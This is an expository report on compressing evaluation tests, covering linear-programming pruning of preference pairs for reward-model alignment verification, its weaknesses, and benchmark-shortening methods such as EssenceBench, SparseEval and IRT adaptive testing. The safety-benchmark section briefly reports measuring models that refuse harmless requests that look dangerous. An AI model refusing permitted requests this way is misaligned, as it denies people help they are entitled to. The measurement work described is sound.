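A linear program, which minimises a weighted sum under linear conditions, can check this. For question k, it finds the weights w that minimise w · d_k, subject to w · d_j ≥ 0 for every other question j and w · d_k ≥ −1. The bound of −1 keeps the minimum finite. If the minimum is 0, no weights can pass the other questions and fail question k, so the tester removes question k. If the minimum is −1, such weights exist and the question stays. The tester has to check the questions one at a time and leave removed questions out of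 later checks, because otherwise two identical questions would both be removed.

### Four pairs and two features

Suppose the two features are accuracy and clarity. In pair 4 below, the chosen answer is two points more accurate than the rejected one but one point less clear.

| Pair | Difference vector | Condition on the weights | Reward model with weights (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | w₁ > 0 | Right |
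| 2 | (0, 1) | w₂ > 0 | Right |
| 3 | (1, 1) | w₁ + w₂ > 0 | Right |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 2w₁ > w₂ | Wrong |

Pairs 1 and 3 are redundant because

(1, 0) = ½ (0, 1) + ½ (2, −1)

(1, 1) = 1½ (0, 1) + ½ (2, −1)

A reward model that gets pairs 2 and 4 right must therefore get all four right, so those two questions are enough to tell whether a model passes. The next table compares the two tests on four reward models.

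| Weights | All four pairs | Pairs 2 and 4 only | Verdict on both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 100% | 100% | Pass |
| (1, 3) | 75% | 50% | Fail |
| (−1, 3) | 50% | 50% | Fail |
| (−3, 1) | 25% | 50% | Fail |

The short test gives the same verdicts as the full test but different accuracies. Three models that scored 75%, 50% and 25% on the full test now tie, so the short test can't rank them. It still detects every model that would have failed one of the removed pairs, because such a model must also fail pair 2 or pair 4. But it doesn't always show what the fault is. The models with weights (1, 3) and (−1, 3) give the same answers on the short test, although only the second prefers a less accurate answer when clarity is equal.

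With two features, the aligned region is a wedge with two sides, so two questions are always enough, however long the original test is. With three or more features, the region is a cone that can have any number of sides, so the shortened test can need many more questions.

### The filter for near-tied pairs

Suppose the person's weights in this example are (1, 1.9). The gap between the two answers in pair 4 is then only 2 − 1.9 = 0.1, while the gaps in the other pairs are 1, 1.9 and 2.9. A reward model with weights (1, 2.1) has nearly the same values as the person, but it gets pair 4 wrong and so fails the test.

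Brown and colleagues therefore filter out pairs whose two options are nearly tied under the person's reward. An agent that is aligned to within the tolerance could reasonably choose either option, and people are likely to label such pairs inconsistently. If the person cannot state the weights, the tester must first estimate them from the person's choices, and a poor estimate can make the filter remove the wrong pairs.

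With a cut-off of 0.2, the filter drops pair 4. Pair 3 is redundant given pairs 1 and 2, so the new test contains only those two. The model with weights (1, 2.1) now passes, but so does a model with weights (1, 100), whose score depends almost entirely on clarity. The filter reduces false failures but allows more false passes.

The tester has to filter before pruning. Pruning first would remove pairs 1 and 3, and the filter would then remove pair 4. Only pair 2 would be left, and a model with weights (−1, 3) would pass.

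Skipping the filter is risky because pruning tends to keep near-tied pairs, which are the ones labellers most often get wrong. The pair whose plane lies closest to the person's weights is never redundant, unless the test contains a duplicate of it, because the weights can move just across that plane without crossing any other. Exact pruning can therefore concentrate wrong labels in the short test, as removing easy questions does.

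### Results in gridworlds and simulated driving

Brown and colleagues tried their tests in gridworlds, simulated worlds made of squares. In one, an agent on an island has to reach a goal without stepping into the water, and two preference questions were enough to verify exact alignment. In a driving simulator, one test still gave perfect results after they cut it from 100 questions to 6.

A pilot with real human labels reached an accuracy of 72%. This is hard to judge without knowing what share of the candidates were aligned, because if 70% were misaligned, a test that failed every candidate would be right 70% of the time. Still, the gap between this pilot and the perfect simulated test suggests that noisy labels are a serious problem for the method.

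The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can verify alignment across infinitely many environments. Later work from Brown's group shows why such conditions are needed. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the weights ambiguous if another environment contains feature differences that never occur in the first. It studies how to choose feedback that teaches an agent the right reward, but the half-space constraints are the same.

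Their algorithm first picks the environments that add the most new constraints and then picks feedback within them. In each of two domains, they generated 50 gridworlds with the same true reward and kept ten for testing. Rewards learned from the selected feedback led to perfect behaviour in the unseen worlds of one domain and nearly perfect behaviour in the other. The same amount of random feedback gave clearly worse results. In the second domain, touching lava had a weight of −8 and the next most important feature −2, but two random paths rarely differed in whether they touched lava, so many random comparisons were uninformative. A preference test has the same weakness if none of its pairs differ in a respect that matters. Pruning cannot fix this because it only removes questions.

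### Each reward model has its own features

No published study appears to have pruned a test for language-model reward models in this way. Work building on *Value Alignment Verification* has been mainly in robotics, for example *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024). The closest work on language models is *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), which compares a model's answers before and after training and infers a reward, with its uncertainty, from the model's fixed internal features. It aims to recover the reward behind the training, not to shorten a list of questions. Whether exact pruning would work for reward models therefore has to be reasoned from the mathematics.

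The starting point looks promising because a scalar reward model usually ends in a linear layer. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) describes removing the last layer of a pretrained language model, then using the remaining network's output as φ and the removed layer's weights as w. Each preference pair then constrains w to a half-space. A generative reward model has no such layer for its verdicts, so the method does not apply to it in this form.

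But Brown and colleagues assume that everyone shares the same features, and reward models do not. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that the preferences of ten leading open reward models differed with the language model they were built on. Those built on Llama favoured "agency" and those built on Google's Gemma favoured "communion", two broad dimensions that psychologists use to describe values. A pair that is redundant in one model's features may not be redundant in another's. For example, if a model represents a bug the same way in Python and Java, a Python pair and a Java pair that test for that bug may have nearly parallel difference vectors. In a model that saw little Java in training, they may not. The tester would have to prune separately for each model and give all of them every question kept for at least one, which could easily be the whole test.

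Exact pruning would also work for reward models if all the candidates used one frozen network and differed only in the last layer. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) came close to this setup in *Reusing Embeddings*. They used the small model Gemma 2B to convert each answer once into a list of 2,048 numbers, then trained many small reward models on those lists. These matched full-sized reward models on harmlessness data but were worse on helpfulness data. The small models were not linear, so the half-space argument would hold only if each were replaced with a single linear layer.

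Even then, pruning would save little computation. With the lists of numbers already stored, Sun and colleagues could typically score a million answers (500 for each of 2,000 prompts) in under a minute. Pruning could still save labels, because nobody needs to pay for a label that follows from earlier ones. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) uses preferences similarly, choosing each new comparison to shrink the region of weights that fit all the preferences so far. It also assumes a linear reward, which the geometry requires.

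### More dimensions than questions

A second obstacle is that a model can have more features than the test set has questions. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model represents a text with 4,096 numbers, while RewardBench 2 has 1,865 questions. Suppose a tester takes one preference pair from each question and the difference vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Then no constraint is redundant, because the difference vector of a redundant constraint would be a weighted sum of the others with non-negative weights. For every pair, some possible last layer would get that pair wrong and the other 1,864 right.

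Difference vectors are usually linearly independent when there are fewer of them than dimensions, unless some pairs are copies of one another. Two questions about the same bug may have very similar difference vectors, but exact pruning requires an exact relation between them.

Having somewhat more pairs than dimensions does not help much either, as a counting argument shows. If n planes through the origin have no special alignment, they cut a d-dimensional space into

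N(n, d) = 2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)]

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Each region corresponds to one set of labels that a linear reward could produce. The other planes cut each plane into N(n−1, d−1) pieces, and each piece is a side of two regions. The average number of sides per region, which is also the average number of questions that pruning has to keep, is therefore

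2n × N(n−1, d−1) / N(n, d)

For 1,865 pairs, this gives the following averages.

| Features | Pairs left after exact pruning, on average |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 18 |
| 100 | 198 |
| 500 | about 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 1,865 |

The average is close to 2(d − 1) when that is well below the number of pairs, so exact pruning removes very little until a test has about twice as many pairs as the model has features. For a model with 4,096 features, that is 8,192 pairs. RewardBench 2 would have only 5,289 even if the tester used all three bad answers in each of its 1,763 four-answer questions. The averages count every possible set of labels equally, so the number for one real test could be higher or lower, except in the last row, where linear independence rules out any pruning.

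*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) points out that some changes to a reward model's weights don't affect any comparison in a data set. With 1,865 pairs in the full test and 4,096 features, there are at least 2,231 independent directions for such changes. Two reward models could therefore have identical score gaps on every pair in the test and still disagree about answers outside it. So a perfect score on the full test or a pruned version would not show that a model's weights are right.

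These results hold for every possible last layer, including ones that no training run would produce. Actual reward models may well get the Python and Java pairs right or wrong together almost every time. A tester can estimate this statistical redundancy from past results, but it is not guaranteed to hold for new models.

### Wrong labels and contradictions

Pruning treats every label as correct. In the example with two features, suppose someone labels pair 4 the wrong way round, so that its difference vector becomes (−2, 1). The labels are still consistent, but they now require w₂ > 2w₁. The linear program would keep pairs 1 and 4 and drop the others. The model with weights (1, 1), which agrees with all the correct labels, would fail, and the model with weights (1, 3), which disagrees with the correct label for pair 4, would pass.

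By contrast, a wrong label on a redundant pair always creates a contradiction, because the other labels imply the opposite. If pair 3 is the wrong way round, its vector is (−1, −1), and the labels require w₁ > 0, w₂ > 0 and w₁ + w₂ < 0. No weights can satisfy all three conditions. The tester can then tell that a label is wrong, but not which of the conflicting labels it is.

The linear program cannot detect wrong labels when the difference vectors are linearly independent, because any combination of labels, even a random one, then fits some set of weights. Exact pruning also cannot remove any questions from such a test.

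Contradictions can also arise when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose one person ranks three answers A over B over C, another ranks them B over C over A, and a third ranks them C over A over B. Majorities of two to one then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The difference vectors for these majority labels add up to zero, whatever the features are. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that no reward model, linear or not, can reproduce such cyclic preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) distinguishes two reasons a reward model may fail to fit the pooled preferences of many people: its features may lose information, or the preferences may not fit any single score.

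Contradictory labels make the linear program misleading. If the difference vectors in a contradictory set point in enough directions, all the weights must be zero, and every further question appears redundant. A tester should therefore check that some weights satisfy all the labels before removing any questions.

### What the repairs give up

One fix is to describe answers by a few features that people can name, such as correctness, length and politeness. The same test can then work for all reward models, and by the counting argument, ten features would leave about 18 questions on average. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses such features outside language modelling. It limits each comparison to two options that differ in at most two features, and when the answers to these comparisons are noise-free, it finds the feature weights by linear programming.

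The guarantee then covers only reward models that use only the named features. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that real reward models do. It added the length of the answer, signs of refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt to a reward model's text representation, and the best version reached a pairwise accuracy of 83%. A slight preference for longer and more positive answers was not enough to explain the model's decisions. Omitting a feature can also remove an important question from the test set. If the features are length, politeness and refusal, an answer that gives the correct dose of a painkiller and one that gives a tenfold overdose can have the same feature values. Their difference vector is then all zeros, so the pair places no constraint on the weights.

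*Probing Preference Representations* provides a benchmark that can check part of this assumption. Each of its six tasks tests whether a reward model's internal representation captures one named dimension of preference. Finding a dimension there would show that the model could use it, but not that the model uses nothing else.

Dimension reduction keeps the model's own features but compresses them, for example from 4,096 to the 50 directions in which answers vary most. This would leave about 98 questions on average, but the pass-or-fail guarantee would hold only for the part of the score that depends on those 50 directions. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) studies the assumption that only a few features strongly influence preferences. If that is true, such compression would do less harm. But a direction in which answers vary little can still matter a lot,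 for example when a single wrong digit separates two answers. In the terms of *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, compression loses information whenever it maps distinguishable answers to the same point. Each model would also need its own compression, so the problem of models having different features would remain.

With fewer features, more pairs become redundant and wrong labels cause more contradictions. The tester then has to accept some violated constraints. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) adds a correction, called slack, to each answer's linear score and keeps the total slack as small as possible. The slack is unknown for new answers, so only the linear part can score them. The method therefore also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. A heavier penalty means fewer wrong comparisons but more slack.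 For noisy preferences, *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* replaces the linear program with a Bradley–Terry fit. Either approach can produce reasonable weights from imperfect labels, but the labels no longer define an exact region, so whether a question is redundant depends on how the tester resolves the conflicts.

A tester can also remove questions that are almost redundant. Suppose that the difference vector of question k is nearly a sum of others, with a small remainder e:

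d_k = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + e

Let A be the sum of the multipliers a₁, a₂ and so on, none of them negative. If the weights are scaled to length 1 and the model passes each of the other questions by a margin of at least m, then

w · d_k ≥ A × m − |e|

Removing question k is therefore safe for every model whose margin on each of the others is greater than |e| / A. For example, with three features, suppose the removed question is (1, 0, 0.1) and the kept questions are (0, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0). The removed question is half of each kept question plus a remainder of length 0.1. Here A is 1, so a model that passes both kept questions by more than 0.1 must also pass the removed one. A model with weights of about (0.05, 0.05, −0.998) passes both kept questions by only 0.05 and fails the removed one.

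With this repair, the guarantee no longer covers models that pass narrowly. If the reward models have different features, the tester also has to calculate the remainder separately for each one, which requires access to its internal representations. The margin is meaningful only after the weights are scaled to a fixed size, because doubling a model's weights doubles all its score gaps.

Exact pruning is more practical in the narrower case where a team defines an acceptable reward model by a short written list of graded criteria and grades every test answer on each criterion. The linear program can then show which of the team's pairs follow from the others, and whether any labels contradict one another, before any reward model takes the test. The team still has to keep pairs whose answers differ only in ways the list does not mention, because the calculation treats those pairs as if they tested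 nothing.

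## Shrinking an existing benchmark from past results

Exact pruning needs proof that one answer follows from others, but a tester with a response matrix can use weaker evidence. If two questions have given the same results for every past model, the tester can probably drop one, as long as new models behave like the old ones. In the invented matrix below, four models answer six questions.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Total |
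|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Q1 doesn't separate the models, Q3 gives the same results as Q2, and Q6 gives the same results as Q4. That leaves Q2, Q4 and Q5. The models score 3, 2, 1 and 0 on these questions, which puts them in the same order as the full test. The tester can also convert the short scores back into exact totals (3 becomes 6, 2 becomes 5, 1 becomes 3, and 0 becomes 1). Only 4 of the 20 possible three-question tests keep the full order, so this selection seems much better than chance.

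Suppose a new model, E, passes Q2, Q4 and Q5 and fails the rest. It ties with A for first place on the short test, and the conversion predicts a total of 6, but its real total is 3, level with C. The four earlier models had matching results on Q2 and Q3, but E passes Q2 and fails Q3. E also fails Q1, which the tester dropped because every earlier model had passed it. E therefore scores 100% on the short test and 50% on the full one, an error of 50 points. The average error for E across all 20 possible three-question tests is 20 points, so the selected test does worse for E than a typical random one.

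A tester should therefore choose questions using some reward models and check the short test on newer ones from different model families. The check should report both rank agreement and score error, alongside the same figures for random subsets of equal size. Rank agreement can be high even when score error is large, for example when every model's score drops by ten points. A small average score error can still reverse the order of two models with close scores.

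### Random subsets as the baseline

Li and Xiong (2025), in *Towards Optimal Evaluation Efficiency for Large Language Models*, treat compression as a search for the subset with the smallest error:

error = √( sum over models of (full accuracy − short accuracy)² )

Nobody can calculate this error for models that have not taken the test, so these methods minimise it for models with known results. The simplest method draws 100 random subsets and keeps the one with the lowest error. Another, simulated annealing, starts from a random subset and swaps one question at a time. It accepts every swap that reduces the error, and accepts a swap that raises it by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T). The temperature T falls during the search, so the method becomes less likely to accept swaps that raise the error.

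They tried these methods and two versions of clustering on MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Random sampling and the two searches had the smallest errors. Random subsets did well on average, but their quality varied from draw to draw.

*Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) presents BestRand, which also looks for a good random subset, and tests it mainly with past results from five models. BestRand beat more elaborate methods when past results came from few models, and stayed close to the best of them when results came from hundreds or thousands. It mattered little which models supplied the past results, except that performance fell when all of them were low-scoring. This is encouraging for a team that has results from a handful of reward models.

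### Representative questions

An older approach, mostly from 2024, keeps one question from each group of similar ones. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, describe the procedure of an early method called Anchor Points:

1. Treat each question's column in the response matrix as a list of coordinates, so that questions with similar results lie close together.
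2. Divide the questions into as many clusters as the short test should have questions.
3. Keep the most central question of each cluster.
4. Weight each kept question by the size of its cluster.

If three clusters contain 50, 30 and 20 questions, a model that passes the first and third representatives gets an estimated score of 70%.

*tinyBenchmarks* (2024) clusters questions by values fitted with item response theory and uses the fitted model to predict results on the omitted questions. On MMLU, it took more than 400 random questions to match the accuracy of 100 selected ones. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 chat prompts, 200 random questions were enough. The method remained accurate when the test models came from the latest three months of data, or six months for AlpacaEval.

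Clustering can be unstable, however. In a later comparison, the average error of Anchor Points on MMLU was 2.0 percentage points with 80 questions but 7.9 with 100. A heavily weighted representative question can distort the estimate if a new model performs differently on it than on the rest of its cluster.

### EssenceBench

*Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines two kinds of redundancy in a method called EssenceBench. Text redundancy is the similarity between two questions' embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model converts them into. Ranking redundancy is the correlation between the two questions' columns in the response matrix.

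Text redundancy and ranking redundancy identify different pairs of problems. In GSM8K, the pair with the highest text redundancy is two problems about the sizes of the same three lockers, one working from the smallest to the largest and the other in reverse. The pair with the highest ranking redundancy is a problem about silver and gold coins and another about marks in a history test. Their stories differ, but both need several steps of arithmetic, and the same models tended to solve both.

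EssenceBench works in three stages.

1. **Filtering.** It goes through the questions in order and discards any whose text or ranking redundancy with an earlier question is above a threshold.
2. **Genetic search.** It creates many random subsets of the desired size. For each, it fits a smooth curve that predicts the full score from the subset score, and measures the error on known models set aside for this purpose. Subsets with small errors become parents. A new subset inherits each question's status, in or out, from one of two parents at random. A few random changes follow, and the program then adds or removes questions to restore the right size.
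3. **Refinement.** It estimates how much each question contributed to the best subsets, then forms three groups with high, low and randomly chosen contributions. It repeats the genetic search in each group and continues with the group that gives the smallest error.

The published filtering rule compares each question with all earlier ones, including those already discarded. If Q2 resembles Q1, and Q3 resembles Q2 but not Q1, the rule removes both Q2 and Q3, even though no question similar to Q3 remains.

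Wang and colleagues tested the method on models from a public leaderboard, using 90% of them to select questions and 10% to check the result. The table shows the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) in percentage points. They applied the same curve-fitting step to the random subsets.

| Benchmark | Random, 50 questions | EssenceBench, 50 questions | Random, 500 questions | EssenceBench, 500 questions |
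|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.69 | 2.77 | 1.04 | 0.38 |
| HellaSwag | 2.57 | 2.26 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| MMLU | 3.50 | 2.41 | 1.17 | 0.60 |

On HellaSwag, the advantage with 50 questions is only 12%. Much of such a short test's accuracy comes from the fitted curve, which also works with a random subset.

The best-known result, also on HellaSwag, comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who report in the abstract of the conference version that 50 of the 10,000 questions kept 95% of model rankings within a 5% shift. A model within a 5% shift moves by at most 5% of the number of models, or ten places among 200. But the tables in the 2025 version show that, with 50 questions, 73.8% of the models stayed within 5% and 94.6% within 10%. Getting 95% of them within 5% took about 150 questions, still only 1.5% of the benchmark.

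The check is also easier than the one someone testing reward models needs, because the selection models and the test models came from the same leaderboard and had the same spread of scores. A new model from an unfamiliar family could resemble model E in the six-question example.

### SparseEval

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SparseEval*, start from representative or random questions and improve the selection one swap at a time. They record a correct result as +1 and a wrong one as −1. Each round has four steps:

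1. Train a small neural network to predict the full score from the questions currently selected.
2. Calculate the network's error for each known model, which is positive if the prediction is too high.
3. Score each unselected question by multiplying its results by these errors, adding up the products and dropping the sign.
4. Replace the selected question that influences the prediction error least with the unselected question that has the highest score.

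Suppose the errors for four models are +3, +2, −2 and −3 points. A question that the first two pass and the last two fail has a score of 3 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 10. It separates the overrated models from the underrated ones, so adding it can correct the network. A question that only the first and third models pass has a score of 3 − 2 − 2 + 3 = 2 and would help much less.

With 100 questions, the average error was 0.83 points on HellaSwag, 0.84 on MMLU and 1.62 on GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues measure rank agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Tau was 0.918 on HellaSwag, so about 4% of pairs were in the wrong order. With 20 questions, the error on HellaSwag was 1.48 points and about 7% of pairs were in the wrong order. The three other compression methods in the main comparison all did worse on these benchmarks, but the comparison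 does not include a random subset.

### Choosing questions and predicting the score

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao treat choosing the questions and predicting the full score from the results as separate steps, whereas most methods combine them. They found that a better prediction step alone considerably improved the older clustering methods. They replace the weighted average with ridge regression, which fits a weight to each question but penalises large weights. A variant also considers pairs of questions, because passing both questions in a pair can be more informative than the two passes considered separately.

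To choose the questions, they use a method called minimum redundancy maximum relevance. It relies on mutual information, which measures how much one result tells about another and is zero if the two are unrelated. The first question is the one with the most information about the full score. Each later choice has the highest value of

information about the full score / average information about the questions already chosen

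In the six-question example, Q4 and Q6 carry the most information because each splits the models in half. If the tester picks Q4 first, Q2, Q3 and Q5 tie for second choice at 2.6, while Q6 drops to 1.0 because it repeats Q4. If the tester then picks Q2, Q5 has the highest value for the third choice at 3.7, compared with 1.5 for Q6 and 1.4 for Q3. The result is Q2, Q4 and Q5, the same test that misjudged model E.

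On benchmarks with right-or-wrong scores, this approach usually had the smallest errors and the best rank agreement when results from 30 or 50 models were available for selecting questions. With very few models, it did badly because the informative questions could not be identified. In that case, keeping a broad range of representative questions gave smaller errors.

Bowyer and colleagues also tried leaving whole model families out of the selection. The leading methods then performed more similarly, but theirs generally remained the best. Differences in ability were a bigger problem, because the predictions were too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest. The researchers therefore advise against using a short test on models much better or worse than those used to build it. A team whose reward models keep improving would have to rebuild its test from time to time.

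### When the judgments are the expensive part

The methods so far assume that each answer is cheap to mark. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, study translation and summarisation, where people have to judge every output. Their software, subset2evaluate, selects the inputs whose outputs are worth showing to people. It offers several rules:

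- **Variance.** Choose inputs on which an automatic quality measure gives different systems very different scores.
- **Consistency.** Choose inputs on which that measure ranks the systems much as it does over the whole set.
- **Diversity.** Choose inputs for which the systems produce very different texts.
- **Difficulty and discrimination.** Fit both values to the automatic scores and choose inputs for which their product is high.

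If no outputs exist yet, another model predicts these values from the input text alone. On translation data from 2023, Zouhar and colleagues compared the human ranking from each subset with the ranking from all the data. Their accuracy measure also accounts for how certain each ranking is. With the same number of inputs from each subject area, random subsets averaged 91.3% accuracy, the consistency rule 93.2%, and its text-only version 93.0%.

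The selected inputs gave the same result as random sampling with about 70% as many human judgments. This 30% reduction is worthwhile when people do the judging, but it is much smaller than the 99% reductions reported for benchmarks with stored results. For a reward-model test, the method is most relevant before anyone has paid for labels.

### Adaptive testing

A fixed short test gives every model the same questions. An adaptive test chooses each question according to the model's earlier results, as many computerised school exams do. It needs a pool of questions whose difficulty and discrimination are already known from past models. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* sets out the loop:

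1. Start with an estimated ability of 0, the average.
2. Ask the unused question that gives the most information at the current estimate.
3. Update the estimate using all the answers so far.
4. Repeat until the model has answered the planned number of questions.

Suppose every question has a discrimination of 2 and abilities follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The first question has a difficulty of 0. If the model passes, its estimated ability rises to 0.52, and the next question might have a difficulty of 0.5. If it fails that one, the estimate falls to 0.16, and the third question should have a difficulty near 0.16. If the model fails the first question, its estimated ability falls to −0.52 and it gets an easier question next.

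In adaptive testing, different models answer different questions, so the tester has to compare their estimated abilities instead of their percentages of correct answers. Every question in the pool also needs a reliable label, because any of them may come up. Adaptive testing therefore saves computation but not labelling, so it is more useful for generative reward models than for scalar ones.

The researchers tested the loop on six safety benchmarks. On every benchmark where a Spearman correlation above 0.90 with the full ranking was attainable, the loop reached it with at least 80% fewer questions. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 questions, it used 99.9% fewer, or about six per model. The researchers also built fixed tests, for example by repeatedly adding the question that most reduced the total uncertainty about the known models' abilities. These tests used 80% to 99.8% fewer questions.

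Each check used ten models left out of the fit, and the researchers averaged the results over 70 to 100 random splits. The checks measure the order of the models but not the error in their scores. A correlation above 0.90 is also easier to reach when the ten models range from very safe to very unsafe than when they are similarly safe.

### Short safety tests

A larger study compares both kinds of short test with random subsets. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions. In each of 20 rounds, they selected questions using three-quarters of the models and checked the result on the rest. For comparison, they drew 100 random sets with the same number of questions from each benchmark and predicted scores from them in the same way.

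They first looked for redundancy between the benchmarks. Three abilities accounted for 77% of the variation among the models: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous, correlated negatively with both (−0.67 to −0.77). An average over all eight benchmarks therefore counts refusals several times and can hide a model's tendency to refuse too much.

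The researchers then built a fixed test of 25 questions for each ability.

| Ability | Score error, selected | Score error, random | Rank correlation, selected | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Selecting questions clearly improved the ranking by truthfulness but barely improved the ranking by contextual harm. Separate tests worked better than one test pooled across all eight benchmarks. For TruthfulQA, the main truthfulness benchmark, pooling lowered the rank correlation from 0.73 to 0.60 with the same number of questions.

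Careful question selection helps mainly in very short tests. With about ten adaptively chosen questions, the score error on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard was 18 to 34% lower than with ten random questions, and rank correlations were between 0.92 and 0.94. With 25 questions, the advantage shrank to 4–21%. With 50, random subsets predicted the score as well as or better than adaptive testing on five of the eight benchmarks.

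Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also showed that chance can easily influence which questions are selected. They divided the models into two halves, estimated each question's discrimination separately in each half, and picked the 25 questions with the highest values in the first. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, these questions kept only 28% of their discrimination in the second half. With fewer than 100 models in each half, the highest estimates were largely due to chance. Adding a statistical penalty on extreme values raised the share kept to 68%.

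The splits were random, so related models could be on both sides of a split. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also warn that the selected questions may not remain informative for future models.

### Redundancy between whole benchmarks

If results on one benchmark predict those on another, a tester may be able to skip one of them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, gathered public scores for 84 language models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3% of the model–benchmark combinations had a score. Their method, BenchPress, gives each model two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and each benchmark two weights, y₁ and y₂. It then predicts

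log(score / (1 − score)) ≈ x₁y₁ + x₂y₂

where the score is a share between 0 and 1. The program adjusts the model numbers and the benchmark weights in turn until they fit the known scores. Two numbers per model predicted hidden scores better than one or three, with a median error of 4.6 percentage points.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos used a model's scores on five benchmarks to predict the rest of its published scores, with a median error of 3.93 points. The five benchmarks cover graduate-level science, expert questions from many fields, competitive programming, general knowledge and visual puzzles. A cheaper set of five had a median error of 4.55 points. The researchers also tested the method on 27 newly released models, using only data from before each release. With five known scores per model, the median error was 4.83 points, so the method lost little accuracy on later models.

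Errors of this size are acceptable for deciding whether a benchmark is worth running, but too large for choosing between two leading candidates, since half of the predictions miss by more than the median error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also point out that a benchmark with predictable scores may still be worth running, because it can show where a model fails.

### Compression without past results

A new benchmark has no response matrix. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) separates methods that use past results from those that use only the content of the questions, such as their text or category. Content-based methods require little setup, but similar wording is only indirect evidence that two questions will give the same results.

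Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More*, selected a short test from 109,043 test questions about mobile-phone network standards. They trained a small language model on other questions from the field and used its internal representation of each test question as an embedding. They sorted the embeddings into 100 clusters and divided each cluster into five bands by distance from its centre. They took 10% of the questions from every band, so the short test included both typical and unusual questions.

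They report a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between the rankings from the short and full tests, but they tested only five models. The comparison sample ranked the five models in exactly the same order, so the ranking doesn't show that the method selects better questions. The method's scores were closer to the full results than the comparison sample's were, with an average error of 0.7 points. But a simple random sample of almost 11,000 questions would have a standard error of less than half a point. The comparison sample missed one model's score by 6.4 points, far more than chance would explain if a sample that large were random. The paper describes the comparison sample as random in one place and as based on an untrained model's embeddings in another. The results therefore give no reason to prefer this method to random sampling.

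*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, estimates redundancy from a language model's internal features. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break down another model's internal activity, represents each question by a small set of active features. Some of these correspond to recognisable concepts. If a benchmark has N questions that activate F different features in total, and cₙ is the average share of those features that n random questions cover, then

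redundancy = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / F

Suppose a benchmark has three questions. If the first two both activate features 1 and 2, and the third activates feature 3, the average coverage is 56% with one question, 89% with two and 100% with three. The redundancy is the sum of these coverages divided by the number of features, or 2.44 / 3 = 0.81. If the questions instead activate features 1 and 2, features 3 and 4, and feature 5, the average coverages are 33%, 67% and 100%, and the redundancy is 2 / 5 = 0.40.

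The Qwen team compared this score with redundancy calculated from the results of 26 versions of a language model. This redundancy is high if small random subsets of the questions rank the models correctly. Across 17 benchmarks, the Spearman correlation between the two measures was about 0.85. Both tend to rise with the number of questions, which could account for part of the correlation. But size is not the whole explanation, because SuperGPQA has 26,529 questions and relatively low redundancy.

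The same features can show overlap between benchmarks. MATH, a set of competition problems, activates 63% of the features that GSM8K activates, while GSM8K activates only 10% of the features that MATH activates. *Qwen-Scope* suggests that a test suite that includes MATH could leave out GSM8K. The redundancy score applies to a whole benchmark, so it can indicate how much a tester might shorten a test but not which questions to keep.

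### Using these methods on reward-model benchmarks

Almost all of these results come from general language-model benchmarks. No published study appears to have compressed a reward-model benchmark from past results and checked the short version on new reward models. The closest work, *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026), selects new pairs on which reward models disagree rather than shortening an existing test. The RewardBench 2 results from Malik and colleagues could supply the data for a study of benchmark compression.

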